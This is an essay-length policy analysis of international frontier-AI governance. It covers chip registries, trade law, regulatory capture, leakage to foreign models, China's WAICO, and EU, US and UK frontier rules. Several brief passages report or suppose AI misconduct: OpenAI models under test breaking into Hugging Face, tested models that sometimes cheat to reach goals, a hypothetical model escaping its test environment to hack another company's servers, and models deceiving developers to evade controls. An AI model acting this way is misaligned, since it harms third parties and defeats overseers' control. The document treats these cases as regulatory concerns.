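Inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but outsiders rarely see inside the data centres where companies train frontier models. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question in Altman's plan.

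Belfield answers that frontier training is hard to hide because it needs enormous buildings, a great deal of electricity and a steady supply of new chips. He suggests giving each advanced chip an identity number in a registry and randomly auditing chips to check that they are where their owners claim. Data centres could also report how much their chips are in use. Under one proposal he cites, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips to learn whether they are in use, without learning what they are computing. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

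These methods could catch a secret training run but could not show whether a company had tested its model honestly. The allies would depend on the national regulator for that. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, has had a similar problem. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but they acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen.

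Governments would be even harder to check. O'Keefe thinks his plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and member states regulate them in good faith. But governments may build frontier systems themselves, or regulate a national champion leniently for security reasons. He admits that nobody yet knows whether members can verify compliance at an acceptable cost.

Trager and colleagues offer a partial answer for cases where states hide what they are doing. After the Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider information from national intelligence services. It limited which staff could see this information and punished leaks, so that states were willing to share it. An AI agency could do the same, although it would depend heavily on the few countries with good intelligence.

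All the plans that rely on chips assume that training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power at a few large sites, as Belfield makes explicit. If better algorithms reduced the computing needed, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites, the case for these institutions would be much weaker, because inspectors would have more places to look and the threat to withhold chips would matter less.

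### Import bans and trade law

Nordhaus thought his tariff would conflict with existing trade law because it would penalise all of a country's exports for something the country does at home. He wanted governments to amend the treaties to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. In his model, he assumed that outsiders do not retaliate.

A ban on AI products is easier to defend legally, because it restricts the products that create the risk. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would probably permit such a ban, though it is debatable whether they cover AI at all. The WTO's agreements on goods and services let governments restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as an excuse for protectionism. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade also allows safety requirements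 and gives particular weight to international standards.

A ban may still have to pass a necessity test. WTO panels consider how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues are confident about the importance of the goal, but think the other factors depend on how governments design the controls.

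Certifying countries rather than models makes it harder for the allies to show that no less restrictive measure would work. An Emirati company whose model had passed every test in London could ask why Germany still bans it. Testing the model itself would restrict trade less, and the EU already regulates foreign providers directly. The allies could reply that a test of the finished model doesn't show whether the company protected the weights from theft or used the model safely in-house, which only a local regulator can check. That argument seems reasonable for the most dangerous models but weak for a phone assistant.

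The allies would also have trouble claiming that their standard was international if they had written it alone. Trager and colleagues expect the controls to pass partly because they would follow internationally agreed standards. They also discuss smaller clubs of aligned countries, which could agree faster and share secrets more easily but would have less legitimacy.

Governments could avoid much of this by relying on the exception for essential security interests, which covers action that a state itself "considers necessary". This would probably be the natural defence for chip controls, but it is less convincing for a general ban on products that contain foreign AI.

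### Keeping members in line

In Nordhaus's model, a small uniform tariff raises the income of the countries that impose it. He contrasts it with sanctions that hurt both sides, such as European measures against Russian energy companies, which are likely to raise energy prices in Europe. Most of the AI sanctions also hurt both sides. A country that refuses to export chips loses sales, and a country that bans cheap foreign models raises costs for its own businesses. His finding that small penalties can hold a large club together therefore cannot be applied to AI without further analysis.

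Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, and each member would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues try to solve this by making the trade bans a condition of certification. If every member had already written the bans into law, punishment would be automatic, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it. Existing export control groups also have "no undercut" rules, which stop a buyer from taking a refused order to another member.

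The same feature could make the system collapse quickly. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, they might set off a chain of departures. A system without the United States would have little to withhold, because American companies design the leading chips and run the largest cloud services.

The United States is also the member most able to act alone, and when it did so in June 2026, its partners lost access along with everyone else. The Next Web suggests that this willingness to act alone could undermine the cooperation that Amodei and Hassabis want. The promise of access is worth much less to an ally that can follow all the rules and still lose the models overnight.

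O'Keefe hopes that procedures in a formal agreement would restrain more powerful members from acting unilaterally. This would protect the smaller allies, but Washington would have to accept limits on a power it already has. The smaller allies could instead depend less on American companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford report, recommends that middle-sized powers develop frontier AI together, and cites Airbus and the particle physics laboratory CERN as precedents. Such a project might strengthen an allied agreement by giving more members something to withhold, or it might give them a reason not to join one led by the United States. Some outsiders may also respond to exclusion by building a rival bloc.

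### Whether the rules favour the companies proposing them

The executives asking for these rules run companies that could easily follow them. In *Behind the Curtain*, Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle certification, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. Critics fear regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. When Altman proposed a democratic AI coalition in 2024, The Decoder likewise commented that his suggestions seemed to favour American technology firms, and OpenAI in particular.

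Limits on chips for China have an even more direct commercial effect, since they hold back companies that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't make the safety argument wrong. Belfield, O'Keefe, and Trager and colleagues had all proposed similar systems more than 18 months earlier, and most of them were academics or policy researchers. They were not entirely independent of the industry, though, as two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft and O'Keefe had worked at OpenAI.

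Belfield responds to the worry about startups by saying that the rules would apply only above a high threshold of computing power. On his assumptions about the cost of training, regulators would deal with five to ten of the world's biggest companies, for which compliance is a small part of the cost of a model. The low threshold in the IAIO example would cover more developers, and Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to adjust it over time.

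The membership of the body that writes the standards also matters. Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded American body under federal supervision, which would begin with voluntary reviews and might later make them mandatory. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept the companies' offer but include government and civil society in the process and make the resulting standards enforceable. Trager and colleagues would also give seats on the IAIO's board to countries without frontier developers.

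Outsiders could judge the allies' motives by how they treat a foreign developer that follows all the rules. Under Altman's proposal, the developer could perhaps earn access on its own. Under the IAIO or the Secure Chips Agreement, its government would also have to join. Amodei's coalition would also require that government to give up AI-powered repression, so a Chinese company could not get chips simply by making its models safer.

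## The view that allied rules drive development away or split the world

The two predictions in this view lead to different advice. People who fear that development, customers or the technical lead will move to countries with looser rules usually want the allies to require less. Those who fear a split into rival blocs may accept strict rules if China and other outsiders help write them.

### Four ways a rule can leak

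*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes regulation as a three-step game. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then either comply or look for a way around the rule. If they find one, the government can tolerate some evasion or extend its rule across borders. Companies can also leave the market.

The simplest way around a rule on training is to train somewhere else. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a January 2026 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, says AI training increasingly takes place outside the EU, where rules are looser. But the United States is an obvious destination for European work, and matching allied rules would mean developers no longer found looser rules there. The argument that allied rules would drive development away therefore depends on moves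 to places such as the Gulf or China, and Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American government could easily block such a move.

Customers can also switch to a foreign model even if no developer relocates. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, points out that AI applications lack the network effects of internet platforms. Someone who leaves a social network loses contact with the people on it, but a company can often replace one AI model with another without much disruption. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) cites a venture capital firm's estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

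Open-weight models can spread across borders without being sold, so an allied ban on publishing models that can help with cyberattacks would restrain only the allies' own companies. According to Chatham House, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 could compete with the latest American models in July 2026.

Finally, rivals can catch up while the allies wait for test results. The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, quotes US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent making this argument on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The stakes look high to people who accept an argument, described by Chatham House, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain an advantage its rivals could never match.

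How much a testing rule shrinks a lead depends on whether developers can keep building while they wait for results. In a hypothetical example, allied developers are eight months ahead of a rival that improves at the same pace, and a new rule adds three months of testing to each model. If developers can build the next model while regulators test the current one, every release moves back by three months, and the lead falls to five months and stays there. But if a model must pass its tests before its developer can use it to help build the next one, the delays add up. The lead falls to five months after the first model and two after the second, and it is gone after the third.

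Rules on release therefore cause much less delay than rules on internal use. But they would not have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

### When leakage outweighs the benefit

Leakage reduces the benefit of a safety rule and can make the rule harmful if the foreign alternative is more dangerous than the product it replaces. Suppose 100 people use an allied model, and each causes 2 units of expected harm. A safety rule cuts this to 1 unit, but some users who dislike the restrictions move to a foreign model with weaker safeguards, where each causes 4 units.

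| | Harm through the allied model | Harm through the foreign model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Rule, nobody switches | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rule, 20 people switch | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Rule, 40 people switch | 60 | 160 | 220 |

With these invented numbers, the rule does more harm than good once more than a third of users switch. An average may also make the rule look better than it is, because people who want help with a crime have the strongest reason to switch. If nearly all the danger comes from a few malicious users, the rule could lose most of its effect even if 95% of customers stay.

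By the same calculation, leakage matters less for some rules. A rule against accidents, such as a model deleting a customer's files, protects everyone who stays, so careful customers have little reason to leave. A rule that requires developers to guard their weights against theft does not inconvenience users. The displacement argument is therefore strongest against restrictions that users notice and fairly weak against security measures.

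### Whether a lead is worth protecting

The law professor Gilad Abiri gives the most direct reply in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He traces this belief through American politics, including a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but that never became law. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

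Abiri accepts the goal of national security but argues that deregulation does not serve it. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that drops its safety rules to move faster gains an advantage that lasts only months. He also argues that regulation need not slow companies down. A review of research on environmental rules found that the rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

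The gap closed while the United States had no federal law requiring safety tests of frontier models, so safety law cannot explain it. This counts against the idea that rules decide who leads. But fast diffusion also weakens the case for allied rules, because if foreign developers match a capability within months, an allied rule delays the danger only briefly. Someone like Bessent could add that a small lead makes it even more important not to waste time.

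The evidence from environmental rules also applies only loosely to frontier AI, because a developer that delays a model by three months may sell an outdated product, while a factory that installs a filter can still sell the same steel.

People who fear that allied rules will drive development away should change their minds if the allies impose a burdensome rule and their developers still keep their customers and their lead. They should also worry less if China requires similar tests for its own reasons, since Chinese developers would then face similar delays. A rule that imposes almost no burden would be a weaker test, because nobody expects such a rule to drive companies away.

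### Harm to the countries that copy the rules

ITIF argues that EU rules damage the countries that adopt them. It calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism" because poorer countries must follow rules they had no part in writing or risk losing access to Europe's market.

Its main example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The European Commission can issue an adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely to a country whose protections it considers essentially equivalent to the EU's. ITIF counted 16 such decisions, but only Argentina's and Uruguay's were for countries in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had adopted similar laws without getting one.

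Those countries also had to pay for enforcement. Kenya's data protection authority reported a 76% shortfall in the resources it needed for 2022–2025. Egypt passed its law in 2020 but still had no regulator in 2022. That year, Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers and issued no fines, which suggests that much of its work was routine paperwork.

Foreign companies were sometimes better placed to profit than domestic ones. In Brazil, the number of Western firms selling privacy technology rose from 0 to 17 in 2021, while 4 domestic firms sold it.

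Some of ITIF's evidence is weak. It cites a study that found restrictions on data flows had cut South Africa's output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8%, but the study covers 2013 to 2018, and the GDPR took effect only in 2018. The figures may show that restricting data reduces output, but they aren't evidence of what copying the GDPR did.

ITIF also cites a study in which countries that obtained an EU adequacy decision increased their digital trade by up to 14%. This fits the complaint that poorer countries are shut out, but it also means that matching EU rules can increase a country's trade when the EU recognises the match. Countries fare worst when they bear the costs of a European-style law without gaining access. If the allies want other governments to copy their AI rules, they could avoid this by promising in advance to recognise the rules of any country that meets a published standard.

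For AI, ITIF points to a 2023 Peruvian law and a bill Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024, both of which sort systems by risk as the EU does. India and South Africa have preferred existing laws and sector-specific rules. ITIF recommends flexible regional arrangements, such as the voluntary privacy cooperation among Asia-Pacific economies.

This argument applies much better to broad digital laws than to frontier safety rules. A Kenyan farming app has to follow a data protection law, but it would fall far below any threshold for frontier training. The burden on governments is a more serious problem, since a country with only one large data centre would still need the full licensing system that Trager and colleagues describe. ITIF's argument would be much weaker if countries with European-style laws turned out to attract as much technology investment as similar countries without them.

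### Why the rules may spread only partway

ITIF complains that EU rules spread too easily, but several scholars doubt that the AI Act will spread very far. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a 2022 Brookings paper written before the Act became law, Engler argues that its global effect depends on the type of system.

Engler, like Siegmann and Anderljung, expected a strong effect on medical devices, and also on other factory-made products such as industrial robots. Even for these products, foreign exporters and governments would influence the details through international standards bodies, so the EU would not set the rules alone.

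For AI in services such as hiring, he distinguished between platforms and local software. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from users worldwide, so the company would struggle to run a separate European version. But a firm that builds a separate model for each employer to screen job applications can follow the Act for its European clients and skip the expensive parts, such as human oversight, for its other clients.

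Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies could easily confine chatbot notices to Europe, but Engler thought most websites would show them to everyone because they are so cheap that a separate European version isn't worth the trouble. A rule that is cheap to follow can spread even when companies could cheaply limit it to one market, although such a rule is likely to be fairly minor.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, also expect a limited effect, but they think the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk are among the most likely to spread. Very few companies can afford to train such models, and smaller companies build on them. A smaller company can't make a European edition of a model it doesn't control, and even the large developers may find it too expensive to make separate versions for different markets.

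Crum reaches the opposite conclusion about AI because he looks mainly at applications, which a carmaker or software firm can adapt for each country. The two accounts are compatible if developers keep one underlying model and their customers build many different products from it. Rules about the model would then have more effect abroad than rules about its uses, which is somewhat encouraging for the allies.

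Almada and Radu worry more about the content of the rules that would spread. The EU can make rules for its single market but has no general power to legislate for fundamental rights, so it wrote the AI Act as a product safety law. Such laws treat risk as the likelihood of an accident multiplied by its severity. This works reasonably well for injuries, but it can miss harms to rights that are hard to measure or that build up from many small decisions. Companies and the public may still assume that a system meeting the European standard respects people's rights.

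Legislatures elsewhere could add their own protections, and Almada and Radu consider this side effect less likely in copied laws than in companies' behaviour. Their concern about copied laws would be mistaken if governments that borrowed the Act's structure routinely strengthened its protection of rights.

Catastrophic risks are also hard to measure. An engineered pandemic would be extremely severe, but there is no record of past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. A country could copy the allies' whole procedure and still have no good measure of the most important risk.

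### Why outsiders should help write the rules

If market pressure spreads the rules only partway, the remaining countries will have to agree to them, and some critics think the allies are about to start with the wrong group of countries. Ryan (2026) replies to Amodei's proposal in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Institute, a peace research organisation. He praises the idea that governments should test models and block dangerous ones, but objects to the plan for a closed coalition.

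Ryan argues that a system to prevent biological weapons needs verification and legitimacy, because such a weapon would threaten coalition members and non-members alike. Inspectors must be able to see what is happening wherever the danger is, which may be in a country the coalition distrusts. Governments are also more likely to comply with rules they helped to write. Developing countries often have weak cyber defences and few spare hospital beds, yet he finds that Amodei's essay mentions them only once, as recipients of benefits.

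Amodei and Ryan both cite the nuclear precedent, but Ryan uses it against Amodei because the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections covered rivals as well as friends. Belfield draws on the same history to support his chip agreement, because governments also restricted exports of sensitive nuclear goods. The precedent seems to support restricting exports while also including rivals in a treaty with inspections.

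Ryan wants a UN General Assembly process on verification, a central role for the countries most at risk in setting standards, and inspection methods that draw on arms control experience. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. This objection applies more strongly to Amodei's plan than to the IAIO, which would give board seats to countries without frontier developers.

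Ryan also admits that wide participation can fail. Governments spent a decade negotiating a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that negotiators should start early. Supporters of a smaller club could reasonably conclude that a decade is too long when models improve every few months, though the United States would also be the leading member of their club.

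Crum also favours openness, but his reason is that nobody yet knows which AI rules work. He applies Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which no central authority sets the rules. Governments agree on broad goals, try different methods, watch one another's results and copy what succeeds. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different where conditions differ.

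Crum finds signs of this in the AI Act. The Act leaves many standards to be set later. It relies on national authorities for most high-risk systems but a central office for general-purpose models, so the EU is in effect testing two approaches. Crum expects other governments to influence the EU as much as it influences them. He does not predict that exclusion will cause a rival bloc, and he says it is too early to test his theory against events. He would have to abandon the theory if companies and governments adopted the AI Act more or less whole.

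Learning from experiments is harder when one failure could be a catastrophe. Governments can compare two kinds of chatbot notice and keep the better one, but they must not wait for a pandemic to find out which test for bioweapon abilities was too weak. Crum's approach therefore suits decisions about the details of testing and reporting better than the decision whether to test at all.

Crum also notes a problem with treating the allies as a natural group. After the Paris summit in February 2025, China and every EU member signed a joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

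### China's governance diplomacy

China already has its own AI governance programme. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan to help other countries build AI capacity in 2024, and a governance action plan in 2025. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) alongside the action plan on 26 July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, promising cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

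The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, sees WAICO as a deliberate rival to the British and American institutes that test frontier models. This supports the prediction of a split, but the coalition that Amodei and Hassabis pitched to the G7 cannot have provoked WAICO, because Li proposed WAICO almost a year before the pitch. The chip controls of 2022 came earlier and may have contributed. The American drive to win the AI race may have too, and the think tank believes Beijing was responding to it. China would also have reasons to seek influence even if the allies included it in everything they did.

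Wong and Fedasiuk think China benefits from talking about development and inclusion while Washington distrusts multilateral forums. They expect cheap open-weight models to entrench Chinese standards abroad. They also warn that Chinese rules put regime security first. For example, a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims.

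Even so, they acknowledge that China's engagement may be more performative than substantive, and they want the United States to take part in multilateral bodies so that Beijing doesn't shape them alone. Theirs is a hawkish argument for much the same step Ryan recommends.

American and Chinese rules on the most dangerous AI risks may be closer than the two countries' diplomatic relations suggest. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that a Chinese framework and an American draft bill use similar computing thresholds to identify the most advanced systems. It suggests a common range of 10^26 to 10^27 floating-point operations and finds the strongest agreement on testing models before deployment. If that is right, rival institutions could still use compatible safety tests, provided negotiators can keep tests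 for weapons abilities separate from political censorship.

A divided system could also be tolerable for ordinary AI products. Lancieri and his co-authors, writing in ProMarket, describe a "benign fragmentation" in which countries keep different rules and accept some evasion. They think this can work when compliance is cheap and economies of scale don't matter much, but scale matters a great deal in training frontier models. They expect like-minded countries to form clubs that then struggle, because the stakes are high and members' interests differ.

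### Negotiating with everyone

Supporters of inclusion disagree about whom to include first. Ryan would begin at the UN. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that the United States and China would jointly lead. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while leaving current applications available. Because the two governments distrust each other, the plan depends heavily on verification.

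Britain hopes to use its presidency of the G20, which includes China, to reach a global AI deal. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, presents the UK as an honest broker. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a December 2026 article for Chatham House, supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but argues that Britain needs the support of both Washington and Beijing.

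Britain would have trouble acting as a broker between the US and China if it joined an American-led coalition that denied chips to China. Chatham House had already advised the UK in July not to follow any American ban on Chinese models, arguing that such bans control who may have AI but do little about what the models can do. It recommended relying on the technical reputation of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had just found that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal.

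The best reply to all these plans is that agreements among all countries tend to be weak. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that in 2026 every G20 member, including China and the European members, backed American principles that favour using existing regulators and addressing demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical ones. An AI-assisted pandemic is still hypothetical, so the principles give governments a reason not to regulate the danger that most worries Ryan and Amodei. Chan and Alden, at the London School of Economics, warn that competing G7-led and Chinese-led regimes could split standards, but also that new global mechanisms could turn out hollow.

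The choices of countries outside both camps would help test the prediction of a split. If governments in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia sought allied certification and took little interest in WAICO, exclusion would look less dangerous than its critics think. If the Manchester Compact produced inspections that China accepted, supporters of a closed coalition would have to explain why they had not sought such an agreement first. If it produced no inspections, that would suggest they were right to start with a small group.

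Some supporters of inclusion doubt that argument alone will bring governments together. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concedes that rapid progress may be politically possible only after a crisis.

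## Whether US, EU and UK rules match closely enough to act as one

As of December 2026, the US, EU and UK have no common safety standard. All three views assume they do, whether the standard spreads through their market, is attached to their chips, or drives developers away. The EU has a binding law on frontier models, and three American states have passed narrower ones. The US federal government relies on voluntary pledges and an unpublished review process, and the UK has a testing institute but no statute.

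### What the EU requires

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as keeping technical documentation, helping companies that build on the model to understand it, and publishing a summary of the training data. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will.

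These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Act describes each duty in only a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, gives the detail. A company can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it must then show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

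Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework explaining how it will judge and control risk. For each new model it must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It sets out levels of risk in advance, tests the model against them and adds safeguards. If the remaining risk is too high by the developer's own criteria, it should not release the model. It sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

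Each developer writes its own criteria, so two companies could both follow the Code carefully and stop at different levels of danger. The AI Office can object to a lax framework, but the EU has not published a single limit on danger for all models. Any allied standard for what counts as too dangerous would therefore be new for the EU too.

In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a provider to fix a problem. If that fails, it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so this is not a licensing system.

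The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay does not affect the duties for frontier models.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously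 injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

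These laws mainly require companies to say what they will do and then do it. California's attorney general can sue a developer that ignores its own framework or makes a false statement about its risks, but cannot keep a dangerous model off the market on the grounds that the framework was too weak.

SB 53 has no requirement about where a developer is headquartered, and it does not exempt open-weight models. A Chinese company doing business in California could therefore fall under it. Because the law counts affiliates' revenue, a laboratory inside a conglomerate like Alibaba would probably meet the revenue test, while an independent start-up with the same model might not.

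*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus on frontier regulation, centred on companies implementing and publishing safety frameworks. That seems right, but a published framework is also the easiest thing for governments to agree on, because each company writes its own.

### What Washington has proposed and what it does

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override the three state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft set a $50 million revenue floor for all frontier developers, whereas the states use a revenue test only to identify large ones.

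The two lawmakers followed it on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte's office presented as a national, risk-based framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill, explains that it would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had come out of committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

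Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, and there are now two other proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would verify what companies do.
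- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

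The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Meanwhile the administration has built something close to a licensing system without a statute. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a voluntary framework for dealing with frontier developers before they release models broadly, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Hashim and his co-authors think the MONITOR Act would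 in effect write this practice into law.

Officials finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that they had not released it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British testers could lose early access to American models. Either way, London and Brussels cannot match their rules to the framework while it remains secret.

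The public part of the American approach is an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text asks for four layers of checks, which include evaluation by outsiders and independent oversight at board level, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

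The US is moving towards outside audits through an Illinois law, a White House pledge and several bills. The EU's Code also calls for outside evaluators. A reasonable subject for a first allied standard would be who qualifies as an auditor and what an audit must examine.

### Britain's institute

The UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, under agreements with the developers. They have technical expertise but no legal power to demand access to a model, delay its release or fine the company. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but its government has not yet passed them.

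The table compares current legal rules and leaves out the federal bills and the White House pledges, neither of which is binding.

| | EU (AI Act and Code) | US states | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any provider that places a model on the EU market | Frontier developers, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Nobody by law |
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations in California and New York | None |
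| Published framework | Full version to the AI Office, public summary where needed | Yes, with redactions | Not required |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; 72 hours in New York | None |
| Outside audit | Outside model testing, with exceptions | Illinois, every year from 2028 | Voluntary testing by the institute |
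| Power to block a model | Yes, after release | None in California or New York | None |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million for repeats, in New York | None |

The EU's incident deadlines and outside testing come from the Code, so they apply directly only to companies that have signed it.

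The penalties differ greatly. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. American rules may therefore resemble Europe's on paper but give a developer in another country much less reason to obey them.

### The same developer under each set of rules

A large developer could already use much of the same safety work in the US, EU and UK. Suppose an American company with $20 billion in revenue trains a model well above both thresholds. It can use one set of results from its tests for weapons abilities in its EU model report, in the transparency report that California requires at release, and in a discussion with the British institute.

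A company could also use one framework for both the EU and California. It would write the framework to satisfy the Code, add California's material on internal use, send the full version to the AI Office and publish a redacted one. The framework would need a section on harmful manipulation for the EU, since California's definition of catastrophe mainly covers weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting alone, and models escaping their developer's control. These additions don't conflict, so the company could satisfy all the requirements by meeting the strictest version of each.

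Incidents are harder to handle with a single document. Suppose a model under test escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers, but nobody is hurt. The Code calls for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model to be reported within five days. The state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that they also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. The company might therefore have to report the breach to the EU but not to New York, and in Britain it could choose whether to tell the institute.

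A shared form would not solve this, because the governments disagree about what to report. They would first have to agree on a definition, including whether near misses count. Near misses are probably the more valuable reports, since regulators want to hear about an escaped model before it hurts someone. The federal draft from June moved partly toward covering them by dropping the requirement of actual harm, but it also left out deception.

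One test cannot decide approval in all three jurisdictions. A British result might persuade the EU's AI Office that a model is safe, but it could not bind the Office. It would also have no legal effect in Washington, where the criteria are secret.

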